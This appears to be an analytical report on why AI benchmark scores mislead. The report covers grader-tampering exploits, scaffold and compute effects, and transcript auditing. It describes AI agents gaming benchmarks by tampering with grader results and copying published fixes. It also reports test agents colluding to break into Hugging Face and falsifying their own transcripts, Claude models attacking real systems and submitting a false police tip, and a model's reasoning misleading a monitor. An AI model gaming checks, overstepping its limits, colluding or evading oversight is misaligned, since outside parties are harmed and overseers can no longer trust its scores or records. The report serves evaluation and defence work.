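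Some of these figures are probably higher than a real model could achieve. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses an LLM judge for some tasks. In BenchJack's attack, the program standing in for the tested model also answered the requests meant for the judge. A real model could do this only if the evaluator had routed the judge's requests to it. On MLE-bench, the exploit downloaded public competition data, although BenchJack's instructions forbid the agent from downloading files. These cases still show weaknesses, but they don't show that a model could pass nearly every task in a normal run.

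### Why separation matters more than single-task faults

Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A flaw that affects m of n tasks can raise the score by at most 100 × m/n points. In SWE-bench Verified, a flaw in one task can add 0.2 points, and the 26 tasks with insufficient tests can together add 5.2 points. A flaw in the separation between agent and grader can add up to 100 points, because every task uses the same grading process.

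If an agent can alter the results that the grader reads, the same method may work on every task, whatever the subject or difficulty. Exploiting weak tests is harder to repeat, because the agent has to find a different gap in each task.

Improving a benchmark's tasks does not stop an agent from tampering with the results. Even if experts rewrote every test in a coding benchmark to accept all correct patches and no others, an agent that could replace the test results could still score 100% without producing a correct patch. Wang and colleagues list a shared environment or reliance on results that can be altered as a main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks.

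But an agent has to take some action to exploit a separation flaw, whereas a weak test can pass a wrong answer from an agent that was trying to do the task. A benchmark with a serious separation flaw that no model exploits may therefore have more accurate scores than one with many weak tests.

### Repairing the flaws and testing again

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, then ran the original exploit again. It now failed on almost every task. They also had BenchJack look for a new exploit in the repaired version, and the results were much worse:

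| Benchmark | Tasks the first exploit passed | Tasks a new exploit passed after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

The exploitable share fell by more than half on only the first four of the ten benchmarks. An auditor who had re-run only the old exploits would have concluded that nearly all ten were secure.

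Wang and colleagues found that repairs held up best when the grader read material produced outside the agent's control, for instance in a separate container (an isolated software environment). If the agent and the grader share a container, the agent can often change the repair itself. For example, in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, trusted software outside the container read the test logs, and other barriers limited what the agent could alter. The new exploit passed 23% of the tasks on that benchmark, compared with 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

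Keeping the answers separate from the agent is not enough to prevent exploits. The repair to MLE-bench moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but a new exploit reconstructed the labels from public data and still passed 74 of 75 tasks.

Wang and colleagues continued to alternate attacks and repairs on the four benchmarks where the first repair had worked best. After three rounds, the exploitable share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The other benchmarks needed a redesign, such as running the tests in a new container the agent had never controlled.

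A result of zero means BenchJack found no exploit, but another attacker might still find one. Claude Code also did both the attacking and the repairing, so it may have missed the same weaknesses in both roles.

A repair can also reduce exploits by rejecting honest work. One OSWorld repair gives zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the machine the agent controls, however well the agent performs. Another fails an agent that correctly recognises at its first step that a task is impossible. In SWE-bench Verified, a repair rejects every patch that edits certain configuration files, although a real fix might need to edit them. Wang and colleagues measured how many tasks remained exploitable, but not how honest solutions scored on the repaired versions. A grader that rejected every answer would leave no task exploitable, so a test of a repair should also confirm that the reference solution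 and several other correct answers still pass.

### Exploitable and exploited

A benchmark can be exploitable without having inflated scores, because a model has to find the flaw, choose to use it and succeed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly show what is exploitable, not that leading models use these exploits in normal evaluations. They add that some exploits might be hard for models to create.

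The objection is weaker when the grader passes empty or faulty work. The 169 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified came from real agents' submissions, so those scores were inflated whether or not any agent had looked for a weakness. The objection is much stronger for an exploit that requires a model to understand the grading software and interfere with it.

How often models exploit flaws in a test varies widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model's score in another is sound. The variation also distorts comparisons between models. Auditors also cannot assume that newer models will ignore a flaw because older ones did. *Maintaining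 Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations generally became more common with newer models until GPT-6-Astra and Fable-5.1 reversed the trend.

Even proof that a model used a flaw does not give the size of the inflation. Let e be the share of all tasks that the model passed by using the flaw, and h the share of those tasks that it would have solved anyway. The inflation is then

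e × (1 − h)

Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' history, which added about 20 points to its score. Its score should have been about 61% if it could have solved none of those tasks without copying, or about 71% if it could have solved half of them.

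To determine whether a flaw affected a particular score, an auditor first needs to know whether the model could have exploited it in the version and set-up that produced the score. The evaluator may have cut off internet access or moved the grader to a separate container, even if the public version of the benchmark does neither. Transcripts can then show whether the model tried to use the flaw, but often not whether the attempt affected the grade. *BenchShield* (2026) found that ordinary run records could connect almost none of the attempts it studied to the grade. The evaluator therefore has to record what the grader read and which process produced that input.

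The most direct way to test whether a flaw inflated a score is to fix the flaw and re-run the evaluation with everything else unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the flaw is fixed, the number of independent runs, and the rule for identifying an exploit. If the score falls by more than it varies from run to run and honest solutions still pass, the flaw probably inflated the original score. If the score stays the same, the benchmark was exploitable, but the original score needs little or no correction for that flaw.

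A re-run may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, but an auditor with complete records can count every pass that relied on the flaw as a failure. This gives a lower limit for the model's score on a test without the flaw, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without exploiting it.

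## Re-runs that change one part of the procedure

An auditor can re-run an evaluation with the same model and tasks but one setting changed, such as the scaffold or the memory limit, and measure how much the score changes. Re-running an evaluation after fixing a flaw is one example of this test. It can reveal effects that nobody would find by reading the tasks.

A re-run that changes one part of the procedure should be compared with repeat runs that change nothing, because scores vary even then. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Scores on small tests vary more. On 15 retail tasks from TAU-bench, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that GPT-4o scored 67% with its best scaffold and 40% with its worst, a difference of four tasks.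 But when the study repeated a Claude Sonnet 4.6 run with identical settings, the score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks, so chance may explain part of the gap between GPT-4o's scaffolds.

### Temperature and providers

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examined how people run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Popular software libraries for running it word the prompt differently and use different defaults for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. One library defaults to 0, two to 0.5 and another to 1.

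Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The six-point range is only about 12 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when the settings stayed the same. Temperature may have had no effect on this test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed the range to the configuration, which is a stronger claim than Epoch AI made.

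The choice of provider, the company that runs the model, had a much larger effect. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several companies that serve open models. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% at the best of 15 providers and below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart. Some providers rejected requests that came too quickly, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. With gpt-oss, one provider never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model did equally well at all three reasoning levels.

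The 40-point gap probably overstates the differences between published scores. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It normally resolves such errors before publishing scores. An evaluator who doesn't check for them could still blame the model for a low score caused by a bad connection, especially soon after a model's release, when providers make more mistakes.

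### Scaffolds

Epoch AI also found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Three later experiments compared scaffolds under more controlled conditions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built three scaffolds of increasing sophistication for *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, which calls the scaffold a "harness". Vats and Golev (2026) compared three existing open-source products in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did the same in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, using a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

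| Study | Tasks | Gap between best and worst scaffold, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4: 8.5; Kimi K2.6: 8.5; GLM-5.1: 13.0 |
| Vats and Golev | 50 from Terminal-Bench Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus: 2; MiniMax M2.5: 8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 642 from SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3: 0.9; Kimi K3: 1.7; Inkling: 7.5 |

The gap depends on which scaffolds a study compares. Zhang and colleagues' simplest scaffold couldn't retry a failed command or check its own work, so adding these features unsurprisingly helped. The existing products already had most of the basic features. Dan and colleagues' two strongest models also solved about 96% of the tasks with every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. The results of the weakest model, Inkling, varied most across scaffolds, and Epoch AI likewise found that scaffolds matter more for weaker models.

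A company's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial coding products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code nor GPT-5 in Codex had a significantly longer time horizon than in METR's scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate.

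Scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they use. In Vats and Golev's experiment, one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for models of similar ability on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In their experiment, changing the model moved the score by at most five points, and six of nine comparisons between two models reversed when the scaffold changed. But they chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, which guaranteed small differences between them. Each of the six reversals also involved at least one gap of 2.5 points or less, which chance alone could produce on 100 tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a poor scaffold lowers scores, but much weaker evidence that scaffolds change how models rank.

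*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of rankings using a larger set of results from 22 benchmarks. Reliability is 1 if a ranking would stay the same under new conditions and 0 if it is all noise. Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

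Adding tasks does little to close that gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

V / (V + I/k)

where V is the variance between models, I is the variance that arises because some scaffolds suit some models better, and k is the number of scaffolds. If V and I are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks it runs, and three give 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 on the leaderboards they studied. Six of their nine main leaderboards included only two scaffolds, so the estimates of I are themselves rough.

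### Memory, time and tokens

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match those on the official leaderboard. The benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any run that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed runs to exceed it for a short time.

For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the company ran one Claude model with one scaffold under six limits, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit at all. The score rose by six points overall, in two distinct stages:

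- Between the recommended amount and three times that amount, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly. Most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
- Between three times the amount and no limit, failures fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than two points of that rise would remain. They came from methods that a tight limit rules out, such as installing large data-analysis packages instead of writing the mathematics by hand.

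The first stage made the test more reliable, and the second made it easier. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic says time limits also affect some set-ups, but gives no figure. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached that limit. Of those, 65 passed anyway with the code written so far, so more time could have added at most 13 passes, or two percentage points. Terminal-Bench gave every task eight hours in version 4.0, and leading models then rarely or never ran out of time.

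The token budget can matter more than either. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual and recorded how many tokens they used to solve each task. One long run gives a score for every smaller budget, because the evaluator can count any task not solved within that budget as a failure. The method may underestimate scores at small budgets, since a model told it has few tokens can plan accordingly.

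AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%. On hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models gained more from it. A safety assessor who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would report about a seventh of the time horizon that a patient, well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

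Extra tokens were only part of the reason for these gains, because the models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in the hacking tests, learned whether each one was right. Larger token budgets also stop helping at some point. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, the model's time horizon barely changed.

### Closing off the published answers

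Re-runs that remove a way to cheat have the clearest purpose. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain at Cursor ran SWE-Bench Pro in its usual set-up and then in a stricter one. The stricter set-up replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages.

Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell 14.1 percentage points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 16% of its original score. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% in the usual set-up but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% in the strict one.

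Cursor's review of Opus 4.8 Max's transcripts found that it had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so, so it could evidently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Dan and colleagues saw something similar with a model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds.

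Comparing results task by task helps to distinguish such an effect from chance. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, in which blocking access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If the changes were due to chance, these two numbers would be similar.

Jain's comparison changed access to both the project history and the web, so it can't show how much each contributed to the drop. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested the effect of the history alone by removing only the later versions of each project, with the internet already off. It treats the resulting score as the better measure of repair ability.

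### How two models can swap places

Developers usually report scores from set-ups they chose themselves. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit unrelated to the government's CAISI, ran both models with one plain scaffold that offers only a command line. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the order is reversed:

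| | Developer's set-up | Common set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Leader | GPT-5.4 by 4.3 points | Opus 4.6 by 6.2 points |

CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, where it scored 54.7%. The scaffold therefore accounts for about 4.2 of the 7.2 points that GPT-5.4 lost. The other three may come from the hardware, chance, or the blocks that CAIS placed on GitHub and project history.

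The common set-up may not be neutral, even though it's the same for both models. A command line with no other tools may suit Claude better than GPT-5.4, just as Codex suits GPT-5.4. If each model gets the better of its two scores, GPT-5.4 leads by 57.7% to 56.7%, a difference well within sampling error on 731 tasks. A buyer who plans to use Codex would learn most from the Codex result.

### Errors and legitimate choices

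Some of these settings are plainly mistakes, such as a provider that cuts off the model's answers. Dan and colleagues found 13 runs in which two scaffolds had led the model to use one version of a program while the grader used another, and the grader crashed. The evaluator should fix such errors and run the affected tasks again.

A better scaffold, a larger token budget or more memory is a legitimate choice, since a real user could have any of them. A re-run shows how much the choice matters, but the right setting depends on the claim someone wants to make. Epoch AI recommends a common scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring how much AI can do. Internet access can also be legitimate, since programmers look things up, and Jain accepts that a test of how well a model uses its surroundings might allow it. But internet access is a problem when the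 score is supposed to show that the model can repair a bug whose solution is online.

In some cases neither setting is clearly right. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with separate safety filters that can block its answers. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the filters describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them may change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a model that scored 90% on a bias test with multiple-choice answers and 99% on the same questions without the choices. The re-run shows that the format affects the score, but it can't show which score better predicts how the model treats people.

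### What two reports must disclose

Two scores are comparable only if the settings match or if someone has shown that the differences hardly matter. A reader can't check either without knowing:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and temperature, the provider, and any safety filters;
- the prompt, and the scaffold with its version and tools;
- the limits on tokens, steps and time, the number of attempts, and any feedback between them;
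- the processing power and memory, including the point at which the system stops a run;
- what the model could reach on the internet and in the project's history;
- the version of the benchmark, any tasks left out, the number of runs, and the treatment of technical failures.

Omitted tasks are easy to overlook. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be from about 67% to 71%.

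Zhang and colleagues propose a standard "Harness Card" for disclosing the scaffold details on this list. Disclosure lets readers see when scores aren't comparable, though it doesn't make them comparable. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* concludes that, in a table of SWE-bench Verified scores Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, only the figures for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could be compared with each other.

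When the first number in Terminal-Bench's version changes, the benchmark must be rerun to replace old scores. A change in the second number means the old runs only need regrading, and a change in the third leaves the scores valid. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads of less than three points on an agent benchmark when reports omit the hardware settings. The scaffold and access results suggest a wider margin when reports also omit the scaffold and access settings.

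## Reading the records of what models did during tests

Even a report that discloses every setting gives only the outcome of each run. One model may pass a coding task by finding the bug and another by copying the published fix, and the test log will look the same. The transcripts usually show the difference, because they contain each model's commands, the output it received and often its written reasoning. They can also show why a run failed, or whether the model took harmful actions that the scoring rules did not cover.

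### How auditors search transcripts

An agent run can last many hours, and a large company produces millions of transcripts, so nobody reads them all. Auditors read a sample, use software to flag suspicious runs, and then check those by hand.

Random sampling works well for common behaviour but is likely to miss rare behaviour. An auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no copying can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the runs involved copying. But *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

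Automated flagging can cover every transcript. Fixed rules can detect things that are easy to define, such as a public web address in a test that should be offline, while a language model looks for things that take judgement. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for long agent runs that combines the two approaches. The user chooses a task, one or more attempts at it, which LLM judges to use, and how many times to repeat their calls. The tool's report includes transcript excerpts so that a person can check each finding against what the model did. The tool can only scan activity recorded in the original log.

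People have to confirm the flags because most flags for a rare event will be false. If a flagger wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, it would raise about 141 false flags on Anthropic's 141,006 runs. Even if it also caught all six break-ins, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had people check the flags and investigated further when reviewers disagreed.

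Transcripts can also help explain ordinary failures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) analysed 2,184 transcripts from 48 combinations of model and scaffold on four benchmarks, including TAU-bench. The judge, GPT-5, used Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts, to flag behaviours such as agents checking their own work. The study then compared how often agents succeeded when a behaviour was flagged and when it was not.

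This comparison can mislead if agents behave differently on hard tasks. Suppose that self-correction raises the success rate from 80% to 85% on easy tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones, and that agents correct themselves in 20% of easy runs and 80% of hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard runs, runs with self-correction succeed 41% of the time and runs without it 68%. Self-correction then looks harmful, although it helps on both kinds of task. Comparing runs of the same task avoids most of this problem.

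### METR's observations of reward hacking

How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the test. Before OpenAI released o3, METR ran it on HCAST, a set of mainly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering tasks. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. It did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run.

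METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench than on the other set of tasks because it could see the whole scoring function there. That made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the two sets used different scaffolds. To separate these explanations, METR would have to re-run the same tasks with the scoring function hidden.

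METR also noticed similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the 30% rate is only for o3 on RE-Bench, and o3's rate on HCAST was different. METR acknowledges that it may have missed some cases on HCAST, and the same could be true of RE-Bench, so both rates may be too low.

### Copied fixes and a changed leaderboard

Copying inflated IQuest-Coder-V1's score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Readers discovered this because the model's developers had published its transcripts. The test environment still contained later versions of the projects, and the model had looked up the fixes there.

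The copied fixes accounted for about 20 points of that score, but the developers' newer figure, 76.2%, is only about five points lower. If copying explains the whole difference, the model could solve about three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself. Cursor found nearly the same share when it re-ran Opus 4.8 Max without access to the answers.

SWE-bench was partly at fault, because the code its maintainers had written to hide the later history had a bug. They said the bug took time to surface partly because only newer models seemed to exploit it. Epoch AI now removes all history after the date of the original issue and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

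Comparing the final code with the published fix would not catch every case in which a coding agent relied on that fix. The software company Superconductor identified 49 such cases. In 32, the agent reused the fix directly. In the other 17, it read the fix and relied on it while writing its own version, so the finished code might have looked original. Versions of xAI's Grok 4.5 produced 20 of the 49 and Anthropic's Fable 5 produced one, but these counts are weak evidence of which model copies more often unless each did a similar number of tasks.

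Copying also affects how to interpret a change in Artificial Analysis's coding index. Codex with GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8 after the firm dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems in five programming languages.

Datacurve, the company that built DeepSWE, had also audited existing benchmarks and, according to VentureBeat, found Claude passing SWE-Bench Pro tasks by reading the fix in the project history. Copying may not fully explain Claude Code's earlier lead, however. When Artificial Analysis removed the opportunity to copy, it also replaced the tasks. GPT-5.5 had scored far lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on the rest of the index, so almost any replacement on which it performed normally would have helped it. Datacurve also had an interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark.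 Cursor's experiment is better evidence about copying because it kept the tasks the same.

According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis allows internet access for one part of its current index but gives an attempt zero if its checks find that the agent looked up the original solution. The score can understate a model's ability to write code, because the model gets zero even if it could have written the fix itself. The score can also overstate that ability when the checks miss copying.

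Artificial Analysis also keeps the output of each Terminal-Bench attempt, so when version 4.1 corrected the graders, the firm could rescore the existing attempts without running the models again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of tasks that require a model to exploit known software vulnerabilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and transcripts.

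Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability could not be exploited, which the benchmark's developers had not realised. Many agents began looking for a way to cheat, usually after receiving one of these tasks. OpenAI had intended to keep all its agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

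The agents seem to have attacked another company's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked partly to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not implemented.

Earlier audits treated impossible tasks mainly as a source of false rejects, which lower a score. ExploitGym shows that impossible tasks can also make an evaluation unsafe, because a persistent agent with no legitimate way to pass may look for another way outside the test. Communication between agents also undermined the scores. Some agents worked together on intended solutions, so a pass did not always show what one agent could do alone. If agents share methods, their results are no longer independent, so ordinary error bars will be too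 narrow.

The investigation had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning of the agents they were investigating. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the investigated agents' communication and activity.

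The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The agents had researched ways to alter them because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Nothing suggests that these changed METR's main conclusions, but an auditor of other agents cannot assume that every command in a transcript matches what the agent ran.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced its judgement when drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

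### The incident Anthropic's first scan missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. It began on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Claude then attacked real systems while trying to complete a fictional exercise. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the attacks. Anthropic said that both it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

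The six runs belonged to those three incidents, but the review had missed a fourth incident. Anthropic explained in September that the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then scanned the missing set and found a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

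Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Filtering for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, left 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic had found the missed incident before this search, while assembling files for an outside investigator.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure recall. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would catch all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

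In October, Anthropic also reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only in October, when Anthropic notified them. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

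Anthropic described most of these actions as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Reading transcripts after a test cannot undo a form a model has sent or a break-in it has carried out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that watches tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent transcripts and found several more faults in its test environments, which models had used without compromising any outside system.

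### How a transcript can mislead

Finding the right transcript does not settle why the model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as Claude had often written in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had decided it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements.

Anthropic changed its view after re-running the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause harm but mostly continued anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were also much more likely to recognise a real system when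 shown each piece of the original evidence without the preceding context. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue the task.

In another transcript, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models behaved better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. In most of the re-runs, the model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. A transcript records only one of many things a model might have done from the same starting point.

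Misleading reasoning can also cause an automated monitor to miss an incident. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the first three incidents, they caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that saw only the model's actions would not have been exposed to that reasoning, but it would have had less information about the model's intentions.

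Some problems leave no trace in a transcript. A model that memorised a fix during training can write it out without opening a file or visiting a website, and its reasoning may not mention where the fix came from. A clean transcript is therefore much better evidence that the model did not look up the answer during the test than that it had never seen the answer. Even to show that the model did not look up the answer, the transcript must be complete, which an auditor can check by comparing it with network logs or other records that the agent could not alter.

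Most readers of a score can't make these checks because developers keep most transcripts private, often for good reasons. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked, and METR could publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the OpenAI agents' reasoning. Publishing transcripts from an ordinary benchmark can also put its tasks and answers online, where developers may later train models on them. A developer can avoid most of these problems by giving outside auditors private access, but the auditors need to know which runs exist. Anthropic's first review failed at this step because it left out some transcripts before anyone had judged them.

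## Checks on whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Many safety benchmarks send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. Test code can't decide whether a written reply is harmful, so evaluators usually use an LLM judge or a keyword search. Complete transcripts are of little use if the grader misreads them. Even correct grading doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, because a model can score well by reasoning well or by being too weak to carry out anything harmful.

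Auditors test graders by having people label the same replies, and they test benchmarks by comparing scores with other measurements of the same models. Both methods can find problems that reading the tasks would miss. The automated audit that flagged major faults in 42.2% of safety tasks examined the tasks and their rubrics but no grades.

### Comparing LLM judges with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on 6,642 replies from four open models. The researchers had used several attacks to try to make the models comply with 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. People rated each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted replies rated 3 or higher as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers, who first had to pass a short quiz, for the rest. The researchers reviewed 90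 of the labels and agreed with 95%.

The study then tested four judges designed for safety work. It used 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text but 53% according to one of its captions. The accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% on one group of replies from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on the corresponding replies from a larger Gemma model. Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless would not have helped much, because harmful replies often got no higher scores than harmless ones. Combining the judges didn't help either, because when three of them were wrong about a reply, the fourth usually was too.

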